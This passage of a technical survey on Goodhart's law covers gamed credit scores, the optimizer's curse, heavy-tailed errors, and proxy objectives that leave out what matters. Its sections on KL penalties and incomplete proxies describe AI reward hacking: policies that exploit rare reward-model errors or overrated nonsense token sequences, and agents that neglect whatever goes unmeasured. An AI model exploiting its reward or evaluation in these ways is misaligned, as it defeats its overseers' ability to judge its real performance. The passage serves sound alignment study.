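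Even a lender who has corrected the intercept will choose a penalty that is too light from society's point of view. The lender picks the penalty that gives the most accurate predictions and ignores what borrowers spend on gaming, which grows with the slopes. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that averaging two formulas reduces this waste. If the two formulas would cause equal waste and have no characteristics in common, their average causes half as much as either would alone.

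### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, much as apps there do to decide on small loans. To measure how hard each behaviour was to game, they paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour at a time, for instance 3 shillings for each text sent. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to manipulate than incoming.

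They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income or some other trait. Some participants faced a standard lasso formula, and others one that allowed for the measured costs. With the standard formula, the typical error in the payments was $4.00 when participants could not see the formula and $4.93 when they could, an increase of 23%. With the formula that allowed for costs, the error was $4.31 when participants could see it, 8% above the $4.00.

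So the correction removed about two-thirds of the damage from publishing the formula. But the average payment was only about $3, and the predictions were poor to begin with. The standard formula for income explained less than 2% of the variation in people's incomes.

Participants also differed in how easily they could game the app. People at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. Björkegren and colleagues note that if everyone had the same ability, gaming would shift everyone's behaviour equally and would not harm prediction.

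### When some people are better at gaming than others

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask what a decision-maker should do about such differences. In their model, each person has a natural action, which is what the data would show if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability, which is how strongly they respond to an incentive to change it. Both terms come from their earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (2019). In the simplest version, a person with natural action t and gaming ability g produces the observation

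x = t + w g

where w is the weight that the decision-maker puts on x. The lender wants to estimate t but sees only x.

If g is the same for everyone, the lender subtracts wg and recovers t exactly. If g varies, a high x can come from a high t or a high g, and the lender cannot tell which from x alone. The lender in this model does not know each individual's g, but it already knows how t and g are distributed and exactly how people respond, so better knowledge of the population would not help.

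The lender can still choose w, the weight on the score, and a smaller w means less gaming. Suppose half the borrowers inflate their scores by 40 points and the rest don't inflate at all. In Frankel and Kartik's model, if the lender halves w, the borrowers who inflate do so by only 20 points. A borrower who shows a score of 700 then has a true score of 700 or 680, instead of 700 or 660. The score is more informative, but the lender uses it less.

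Suppose t and g are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The variance of x is then 1 + w², of which w² comes from gaming, and the best linear prediction of t puts a weight of 1/(1 + w²) on x. A naive lender who fits the formula to data without gaming gets a weight of 1. Once the lender uses that weight, gaming accounts for half the variance in x, and the best weight for the new data is 0.5. A lender who keeps refitting ends up at 0.68, where the weight in use is also the best one for the data it produces.

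Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point, and prove that the decision-maker should always put less weight on the data than the fixed point does. They split the average squared error into information loss, which remains even after making the best linear prediction from x, and misallocation, which is the extra error from using a different weight.

| Weight used | Best weight for the resulting data | Information loss | Misallocation | Total error |
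|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Total error is lowest at a weight of 0.59. Misallocation is at its minimum of zero at the fixed point, so lowering the weight slightly from there adds almost no misallocation but noticeably reduces information loss, and total error falls. In this example, the naive weight of 1 does no better than ignoring the data.

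The lender also has to commit to the lower weight. Once borrowers have responded to a weight of 0.59, the lender's data will support 0.74, and any analyst who looks at the data will recommend the increase. If borrowers expect the lender to raise the weight, they will game more from the start. Competition adds to the pressure, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses out to banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point. They think a large search engine is better able to commit, because websites adjust to its rules in particular.

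In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9%. The gain can be far larger when the people with the highest natural actions are the worst at gaming. In an extreme case, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed weight is almost perfectly accurate.

The advice to underuse data also depends on what the decision-maker wants. A college may value the ability to prepare for a test as well as general aptitude, and a larger weight on the test reveals more about that ability. With the numbers above, a college should put more weight on the test than the fixed point does if that ability makes up more than about 38% of what it values. An employer who benefits directly from the extra effort may also want a larger weight. The results cover only linear rules, and Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that other rules can typically do better.

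### Getting everyone to game

Differences in gaming cause the harm, so a lender might also try to remove them by encouraging everyone to game. Gamba and Hennessy find in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* that this can work. In one version of their model, each borrower chooses whether to raise a characteristic by a fixed amount, at a private cost that varies across borrowers.

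If the characteristic has little effect on repayment, the lender does best with a slope below the true one, so that few people manipulate the characteristic. If it has a large effect, most borrowers will manipulate it anyway, and the lender does best with a slope above the true one, so that the rest do too. In the 700-point example, the lender would get the borrowers who don't inflate their scores to inflate them by 40 as well, and then subtract 40 from everyone's score.

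The lender can correct for manipulation perfectly if even the borrower with the highest cost saves more in interest by manipulating than it costs them. The lender can keep the true slope, lower the intercept, and predict as well as if nobody could manipulate. But every borrower still pays to manipulate, and the lender's objective leaves those costs out.

The result also relies on manipulation being a yes-or-no choice. When Gamba and Hennessy tried quadratic costs, under which borrowers manipulate by varying amounts, the best slope and intercept were almost identical to those at the fixed point.

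### How often the lender could know enough

The exact corrections need clean data, which a lender has only if its records go back to before people had a reason to manipulate them. That is plausible for a new formula, but much less so for credit scores that borrowers have been trying to raise for years. The corrections also assume that gaming leaves the true outcome unchanged. A student who raises a test score by learning the subject has changed what the examiner wants to predict, so subtracting the gain would be a mistake.

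The lender must also know the costs of gaming. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study rules that accept or reject people. They agree that, for many kinds of cost, a designer who can predict how people will respond loses no accuracy to gaming, but they call this assumption unrealistic. They prove that, however small the error in the assumed costs, there is some population in which a rule that makes no mistakes under those costs does no better than chance under the true ones.

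This is a worst case, with a population constructed to exploit the particular error. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a formula fitted with correct costs had an average squared error of 1.9. When they doubled the costs and ignored how the characteristics interact, the error rose to 10.8. Ordinary regression, which ignores gaming, had an error of 3,961. So a rough estimate of the costs can be far better than none, but this isn't guaranteed.

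Even a rough estimate of the costs of gaming a score is difficult to get. Björkegren and colleagues say an experiment like theirs is probably not feasible in many settings. As a cheaper method, they asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these predictions were too low overall, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead choose the rule that performs best in the worst case over a set of plausible costs, which helps only if the set includes the true costs.

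Even if a lender measures the cost of gaming correctly, its scoring rule may change that cost. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of US colleges that stopped requiring admissions tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand for test preparation fell, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Each year's admissions rule therefore affected what gaming would cost the next year's applicants. In simulations partly based on admissions data, a college that took this effect into account was less accurate in the first year but made fewer errors overall, partly because its choice of rule made later gaming more expensive.

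It is therefore most realistic to treat the relation between score and goal as known when a lender applies a simple new formula once, to people with similar opportunities to game it. The Kenyan experiment met most of these conditions, and it had clean data and measured how hard the score was to game. But its participants differed so much in their ability to game the score that no single subtraction would have been right for all of them.

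## Picking the best of many noisy measurements

The people in the Kenyan experiment raised their scores on purpose, but a score can also be misleading when nobody tries to game it. In regressional Goodhart, V is U plus a random error, so the option with the highest V tends to have a high error as well. How well a designer can correct for this depends on what they know about the errors.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that picking the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased (its error averages zero). If three options are all worth 0, and each is measured with an independent error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), the highest estimate averages 0.85. Whoever picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 options the gap grows to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's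 Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

The gap is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler initially overstated how fast the gap shrinks because of an error in their simulation. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 92% of the time.

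Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, which doesn't have to mean a bad choice. When three options are all worth 0, no other choice would have been better. But the optimism can still do harm before that choice is reached. Gelman considers a decision tree in which chance puts someone in one of several situations, and they choose between two options there. If they value the tree using the estimate of whichever option looks better in each situation, they overvalue it and might pay too much to enter it.

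Picking the option with the highest estimate can mean picking a bad one when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate comes from the second group about nine times in ten.

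### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with the conditional expectation, E[U given V], and rank the options by that. This requires a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors.

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, after a reading of v the probability density of a true value u is proportional to

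exp(−(u − μ)²/2τ²) × exp(−(v − u)²/2σ²)

Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents, and the sum is a quadratic in u:

−½ (1/τ² + 1/σ²) u² + (μ/τ² + v/σ²) u + a constant

This is the exponent of another normal curve. Its mean is where the quadratic peaks, so

E[U given V = v] = (μ/τ² + v/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²) = μ + (v − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The formula pulls every reading towards the prior mean, and pulls harder when the error variance is larger. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

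Shrinking readings toward the prior mean can reverse their ranking. If the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1, a reading of 3 with an error variance of 3 keeps 1/(1 + 3) of its distance from the mean and becomes 0.75. A reading of 2 with an error variance of 1 keeps half and becomes 1. The second option is the better choice, although its reading is lower.

If all the options have the same prior and the same error variance, every reading shrinks towards the prior mean by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The designer can take the option with the highest V, and needs the formula only to estimate its true value. If the priors differ, the ranking can change even if the error variances are equal. If the prior and error variances are all 1, a reading of 2 from a group with prior mean 0 becomes an estimate of 1, while a reading of 1.8 from a group with prior mean 1 becomes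 1.4.

In Arbital's example, the best-looking of the five noisy options typically has an estimate of about 96, and the best-looking of the other five has an estimate of about 12. Under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, the 96 shrinks to less than 4 and the 12 barely changes.

The correction also removes the disappointment, on average. Suppose three true values come from the standard normal prior and each measurement has an error variance of 1. The highest reading then averages 1.20, and the option with that reading is worth 0.60 on average, which matches the formula. But these averages are taken over all the true values the prior allows. If all three options are worth exactly 0, the corrected estimate of the winner still averages 0.42.

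A designer with many options can partly learn the prior from the readings. The variance of the readings is τ² + σ², so a designer who knows σ² can subtract it to estimate τ². *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains a version of Smith and Winkler's method for someone who is unsure of μ as well. This version shrinks each estimate towards a mixture of the initial guess at μ and the average of all the estimates.

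A search can also select for mistakes in the correction. If the designer thinks the noisy reading of 3 has an error variance of 1 when it is really 3, the reading shrinks only to 1.5 and wins again. With thousands of options, the winner is likely to be one whose error variance the designer has underestimated. Arbital makes this point about searches over very large spaces. It uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's name "Goodhart's curse" for the general problem that an agent optimising a proxy hard tends to find the places where the proxy overstates the true value, and that a more powerful agent finds more of them. Errors that all the options share do not cause this problem, since adding 5 to every reading does not change the ranking.

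### Rare errors that are very large

When errors are normal, a higher reading always means a higher expected true value. With other errors, this can fail. For example, suppose the true value U is standard normal, and the error is 0 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01.

A reading of 3 almost certainly has no error, since an error of 100 would mean a true value of −97, so that option is worth 3. A reading of 100 could mean a true value of 100 with no error or a true value of 0 with an error of 100. A true value of 100 is so improbable under a standard normal distribution that this option is worth about 0. An agent that knows the error distribution therefore prefers the option with the reading of 3.

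An agent might instead know the mean and variance of the errors, 1 and 99, but assume that the errors are normally distributed. It subtracts 1 from each reading and divides the result by 100. The reading of 100 becomes 0.99 and the reading of 3 becomes 0.02, so the agent prefers the 100. Assuming a different variance would not help, because shrinking both readings by the same factor never changes their order.

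The informed agent values a reading of 103 at 3, the same as a reading of 3, rather than simply distrusting high readings. Among 1,000 options, it can find the one with the highest true value, which averages about 3.2. The agent that assumes normal errors picks the highest of the ten or so readings near 100, and the true value of its choice averages about 1.5. The loss is limited because all the large errors are the same size, so a good option among those ten still stands out. If the errors vary in size without limit, the search increasingly selects for large errors.

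Heavy tails are central to the mathematical work on this problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy tail as one that falls more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x grows.

Suppose the true value U is standard normal and a measurement reads 10. If the error is also standard normal, a true value of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 plus an error of 10, because under normal distributions two moderately unusual values are far more probable than one extremely unusual one. If the density of the error instead falls as 1/x⁴, a power law, the true value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. A high reading is then evidence of a large error and gives almost no information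 about U.

### What happens as the threshold rises

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep only the options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. As they raise the threshold, they track the average true value of the remaining options and the correlation between U and V among them. The error is independent of U in all but one of their cases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* follows the same approach but drops that assumption in two cases.

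| True value U | Error | Average U as the threshold rises | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal | Normal, correlated with U, smaller variance than U | Keeps rising | *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* |
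| Exponential | Power law, larger when U is low | Falls to 0, the minimum | *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* |
| Exponential, all values negative | Power law, heavier tail when U is lower | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Exponential errors are the borderline case between light and heavy tails. Once the threshold is above every possible true value, raising it further reduces every option's chance of passing by the same proportion, so the mix of options that pass stays the same. Their average true value therefore levels off, at 0.90 when the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 when it is 1.

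With power-law errors, the correlation between U and V among the top options can become negative. Suppose the density of the error falls as 1/x^3.5, so that errors above any level x average about 1.67x. Options worth 1 need an error of at least 3 to pass a threshold of 4, so those that pass have an average reading of 1 + 5 = 6. Options worth 0 need an error of at least 4, so those that pass average about 6.7, which is higher than the average for the options worth 1.

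On this basis, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against relying on correlation. They suggest that if the overall correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about the top half of the options, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is a rough guide for bounded goals with power-law errors, and other distributions give very different answers. If both U and the error follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1. Even in one example where the error had the thicker tail, selection became harmful only when it was stricter than roughly the top one in four million.

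For normal variables that may be correlated, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives a formula. Write a for the variance of U, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If a is larger than b, the average true value of the selected options always grows with m. The paper calls this result benign because the goal keeps improving, even though the correlation between U and V among the top options still fades to zero. This can fail when a is smaller than b. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a threshold of 8 selects options worth about −2 on average. The errors here vary more than the true values and tend to be high where the true values are low, so light tails alone don't ensure that the goal improves.

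In the paper's heavy-tailed case, a lighter tail is worse. With the smallest possible error set to 1, the average true value falls roughly as 1/m² if the density of the error falls as 1/x³, and as 1/m⁴ if it falls as 1/x⁵. This happens because large errors in the example are closely tied to low true values, and more closely when the tail is lighter. This is only one constructed case, but it shows that thinner tails are not always safer.

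El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case has the same cause. The error has the heaviest tail for the worst options, so a high enough threshold selects them. The mean and variance don't show this problem, because the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of U.

Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails. U is standard normal. The error is zero for options with U outside the range −1 to 1, and normal with mean 0 and a larger variance for options within it. The highest readings then nearly all come from the noisy middle group, so the average true value cannot climb past 1 however high the threshold goes. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because within the middle group a higher true value still makes it easier to pass.)

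### Why a KL penalty can fail

Companies that train language models on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new policy and the original model. They hope that a policy close to the original can't exploit the reward model's errors very much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the reward has a heavy tail. For any reward target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

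Suppose the chance that the original model's response gets a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. Now suppose a new policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is higher by about 15, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15 nats.

A more extreme policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by about 15, but its divergence is even smaller, at about 0.0003 nats. If the rewards had been standard normal, raising the average by 15 would have required a divergence of at least 112 nats.

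The proof follows the same steps for any heavy tail. The new policy gives rewards above t a total probability of c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. For large t, the cost in KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(V > t) )

The penalty shrinks to zero as t increases if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than t. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows as t², so the penalty rises.

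If the true value U has light tails, a small divergence can change its average only slightly. For example, if U is standard normal under the original model, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change its average by at most about 0.02. The policy in the example therefore gains 15 in proxy reward and almost nothing in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy is no worse than the original model. The argument holds even if error and true value are not independent.

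The positive result assumes that U and the error are independent and both have light tails, and that U has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any average true value.

The failure theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, it is more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow, which may let the true value grow too. They think failure is more likely when the trainer holds the divergence at a fixed level, because a policy that already gets huge rewards from a few exploits gains more from making those exploits more extreme, even if ordinary quality falls.

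Keeping the best of n draws is less exposed to very rare responses, because one that the original model produces once in a billion tries will rarely turn up in a thousand draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected reward of the best draw grows at most as a power of log n if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. When θ is below 1, this condition allows some heavy tails, but not power laws.

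For trained policies, they propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio between the new policy and the original model, averaging over the original model's responses. Squaring gives large ratios more weight. In the example above, the first policy makes its rare responses ten million times as likely, and its divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats instead of 0.15. The more extreme policy has a divergence of 18.4 nats, so the divergence no longer shrinks as a policy moves further into the tail.

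Under the same condition on the tails, Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. The proof does not directly cover the true value. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, they used scores from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true value. These scores rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty but eventually fell under the KL penalty.

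A designer can also bound the reward so that it has no tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error when the true goal is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading program with bounded rewards gets the same penalty for every loss past the bound, however large.

### How much data can show about a tail

All these corrections depend on the shape of the tail of the error distribution, which is hard to observe because the errors in it are rare. In the earlier example, where an error of 100 occurs 1% of the time, a designer who compares 100 readings with the true values has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, and could reasonably conclude that the measurements are perfect. But an agent that then picks the highest of 10,000 readings will almost certainly pick one with this error.

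A larger search requires more checks for rare errors. To be 95% confident that an error occurs less than once in a million readings, a designer needs about three million checks without seeing one. Beyond the range of the data, any estimate of the error distribution's tail is an extrapolation from an assumed family of curves.

A further difficulty with language models is that nobody observes U directly, so researchers have mostly measured the tail of the reward and drawn conclusions about the error from that. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). They also used one of the two, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed reward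 as a strong sign of light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would be hidden only if another heavy tail cancelled it.

They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence for 1% of outputs would raise a policy's average reward by less than 0.03 and require more than 13 nats of KL divergence, so it would not be an efficient exploit. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

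Later measurements give less reason for confidence. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, they use "heavy" in a different sense. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a tail heavy if many responses score close to the maximum. They also warn that their estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 responses and can go wrong if the rewards form several clusters. Their results still suggest that a single measurement for a whole reward model may hide much of the variation between prompts.

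Zhang and colleagues report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which agrees with the earlier finding. They then trained a model to find token sequences, including nonsense, that a reward model overrates. With a KL penalty, the rewards had a visibly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A Rényi penalty made the tail lighter. So a tail that looks light in a random sample can become heavy once an agent optimises, and a measurement made beforehand may not describe the responses the agent eventually produces.

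*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that designers cannot tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, which fits the difficulty of measuring tails. It argues for a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI. It also calls harm plausibly the default under strong optimisation. That claim goes further than the theorems, which cover only a few families of distributions, including some where strong optimisation has good results.

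A designer who can't measure the tail in advance can still check the options that a search picks. In the example with errors of 100, checking options at random could easily miss the problem, but checking the true value of a few options with readings near 100 would reveal it.

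## An objective that leaves out some of what matters

A content recommender that ranks posts by clicks and watch time can measure both perfectly and still do harm, because its owners also care about things the ranking formula omits. Shrinking noisy readings does not fix this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose proxy V accurately measures some of what matters and leaves out the rest.

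Their example is a recommender whose designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value U is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement.

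Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. If the agent shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy V | True value U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
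| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The designers want the agent to stop at the second row. An agent that maximises V also takes the last step, which adds 0.14 to the proxy but lowers the true value by 1.86.

### Why the agent uses up whatever the proxy omits

In the general model, the world has L attributes, and U increases whenever one of them increases and the others stay the same. A constraint function C measures resource use, which also increases with each attribute, and C must not exceed zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy V includes fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. The model assumes only that the agent changes the world gradually and that V converges to the highest value that resources allow.

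Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If diversity were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad. If the attributes the objective omits matter little, the designer may want the agent to put no resources into them.

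### When the loss has no limit

How bad the final state is depends partly on how low the floors are. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, uses an example with two attributes, such as happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, and resources require that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, the result depends on the floor for beauty:

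| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Beauty uses hardly any resources when it is already low, so cutting it further adds almost no happiness. The agent cuts it anyway, and the true value falls without limit as the minimum allowed level of beauty is lowered.

Theorem 2 gives the exact condition for this to happen with every incomplete proxy. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that resources allow and that have a true value of at least u must be compact for every u, meaning it includes its own boundary and does not go on forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either uses up the resources or brings the true value below u. If this condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level, as long as an attribute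 the proxy leaves out has a low enough floor.

The proof is easiest to follow with u = 0 in Neth's example. Among the states with a total of at least 0, the happiest has x = 4.318. Compactness guarantees that this happiest state exists. If the floor permits, cutting beauty a little from there frees resources for slightly more happiness, which raises x. Every state with x above 4.318 has a total below 0, so an agent that pushes x towards its maximum of 4.322 must end up in one of those states.

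If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this result. In another of Neth's examples, resources limit x + y to at most 5, and the true value is x + 2y. An agent that maximises y gives up one unit of x for each extra unit of y. Since a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x, each trade increases the true value. But an agent that maximises x makes the reverse trade, and the lower y is allowed to fall, the more true value is lost.

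Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe such trades using an attribute's sensitivity, which is the true value added by a small increase in the attribute, divided by the amount of the resource limit that the increase uses up. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). This is 0.5 for revenue at its starting level of 1 and only 0.07 for diversity at 7, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises true value at first. The sensitivities are equal when both attributes reach 5, and moving more resources to revenue after that lowers true value. Diminishing returns like these are the usual reason Theorem 2's condition holds.

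### Wrong weights and missing ones

A proxy can also include every attribute but give some of them the wrong weight. Jobst Heitzig and Simon Dima study this in a post from Heitzig's series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024). Their agent divides a household's budget among several goods. The true value is the sum of c log f over all goods, where c is a good's weight and f is the fraction of the budget spent on it.

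The best budget gives each good a fraction equal to its share of the total weight. An extra penny spent on a good is worth c/f, and at the best budget this has to be the same for every good, or the agent could gain by moving a penny. An agent with the wrong weights uses its assumed shares instead. If the true shares are p and the assumed shares are q, the household loses

total weight × the sum over all goods of p log(p/q)

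The sum is the KL divergence between the true and assumed shares, and it measures how much is lost by using the wrong weights. Earlier, KL divergence measured how far a search had moved from ordinary options.

Suppose the true shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent assumes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first good contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) = −0.09 to the sum, the second contributes 0, and the third contributes 0.2 × log 2 = 0.14. The loss is about 0.05 per unit of weight, which is as bad as having a budget about 5% smaller and spending it perfectly. The loss grows as the assumed share of the third good shrinks (with the difference going to the first good):

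| Assumed share of the third good | Loss per unit of weight | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 59% |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

An agent that underrates a good a hundredfold or more still does much better than one that leaves it out entirely. But very large errors in the weights can make strong optimisation reduce true value. Heitzig and Dima simulated agents choosing among 1,000 random budgets. When the assumed weights were typically wrong by a factor of about 3, average true value rose with the agent's ranking all the way to the top. When they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, it peaked near the 950th budget, counting up from the lowest-ranked, and dropped sharply among the top 50.

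A small weight protects a good this much only because the logarithm makes the first penny spent on it extremely valuable. Without such diminishing returns, an agent maximising a proxy can spend nothing on an attribute that the proxy includes. For example, a restaurant might divide a budget of 10 between the number of meals, m, and their quality, q, with a true value of √m + √q. The best split is 5 and 5, for a value of 4.47. An agent that maximises 1.01m + q spends everything on the number of meals and gets 3.16. The proxy's weights are nearly equal, as they should be, but under it the tenth unit spent on meals counts as much as the first.

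*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar restaurant to illustrate a general theorem. The theorem covers worlds in which every attribute has a limited range, and proxies that increase with every attribute people value. For every state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some proxy of this kind has its highest value at that state. A powerful enough agent with the wrong trade-offs could therefore end up at any of these states, however little people value it. In the restaurant, the worst states on the frontier are worth 3.16, so fully optimising a proxy of this kind can't give a final result worse than that. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

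An agent may give some weight to the true goal as well as to its evaluation score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models such an agent dividing a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. For example, suppose two kinds matter equally, each grows with the square root of effort, and the agent gives half its weight to the score and half to the true goal. If the evaluators measure only the first kind, it gets 80% of the effort and the second still gets 20%. With one unit of effort, total quality is 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split and 1 if the agent ignored the second kind. Wang and Huang trace the idea to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort towards tasks that are easier to measure.

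Wang and Huang also expect proxies to become less complete as AI agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. But the number of pairs doesn't measure how important the missing checks are, and many of the interactions may hardly matter.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when a proxy fails, and that it is both too weak and too strong.

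The condition is too weak because a floor can limit how far an attribute falls. In the happiness example, the condition holds whatever the floor for beauty is. But if that floor is 0 and the world starts with 2 of each attribute, maximising happiness raises the true value from 4 to 4.25.

The condition is too strong because it rules out any U that has a lower limit. Suppose the true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) instead of x + y. This is always between 0 and 1, and it ranks all states in the same order, so the best state and the agent's choices are unchanged. But the condition fails, because every state now has a true value of at least 0 and, without floors, the set of states that resources allow is unbounded.

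Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, an agent that maximises the proxy then misses the best state, though it may still improve on the start. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor at the start, and that every possible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, the agent then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. In the happiness example with a floor of 0, Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, since 6 is more than 4.25, and fails if it starts with 2 of each.

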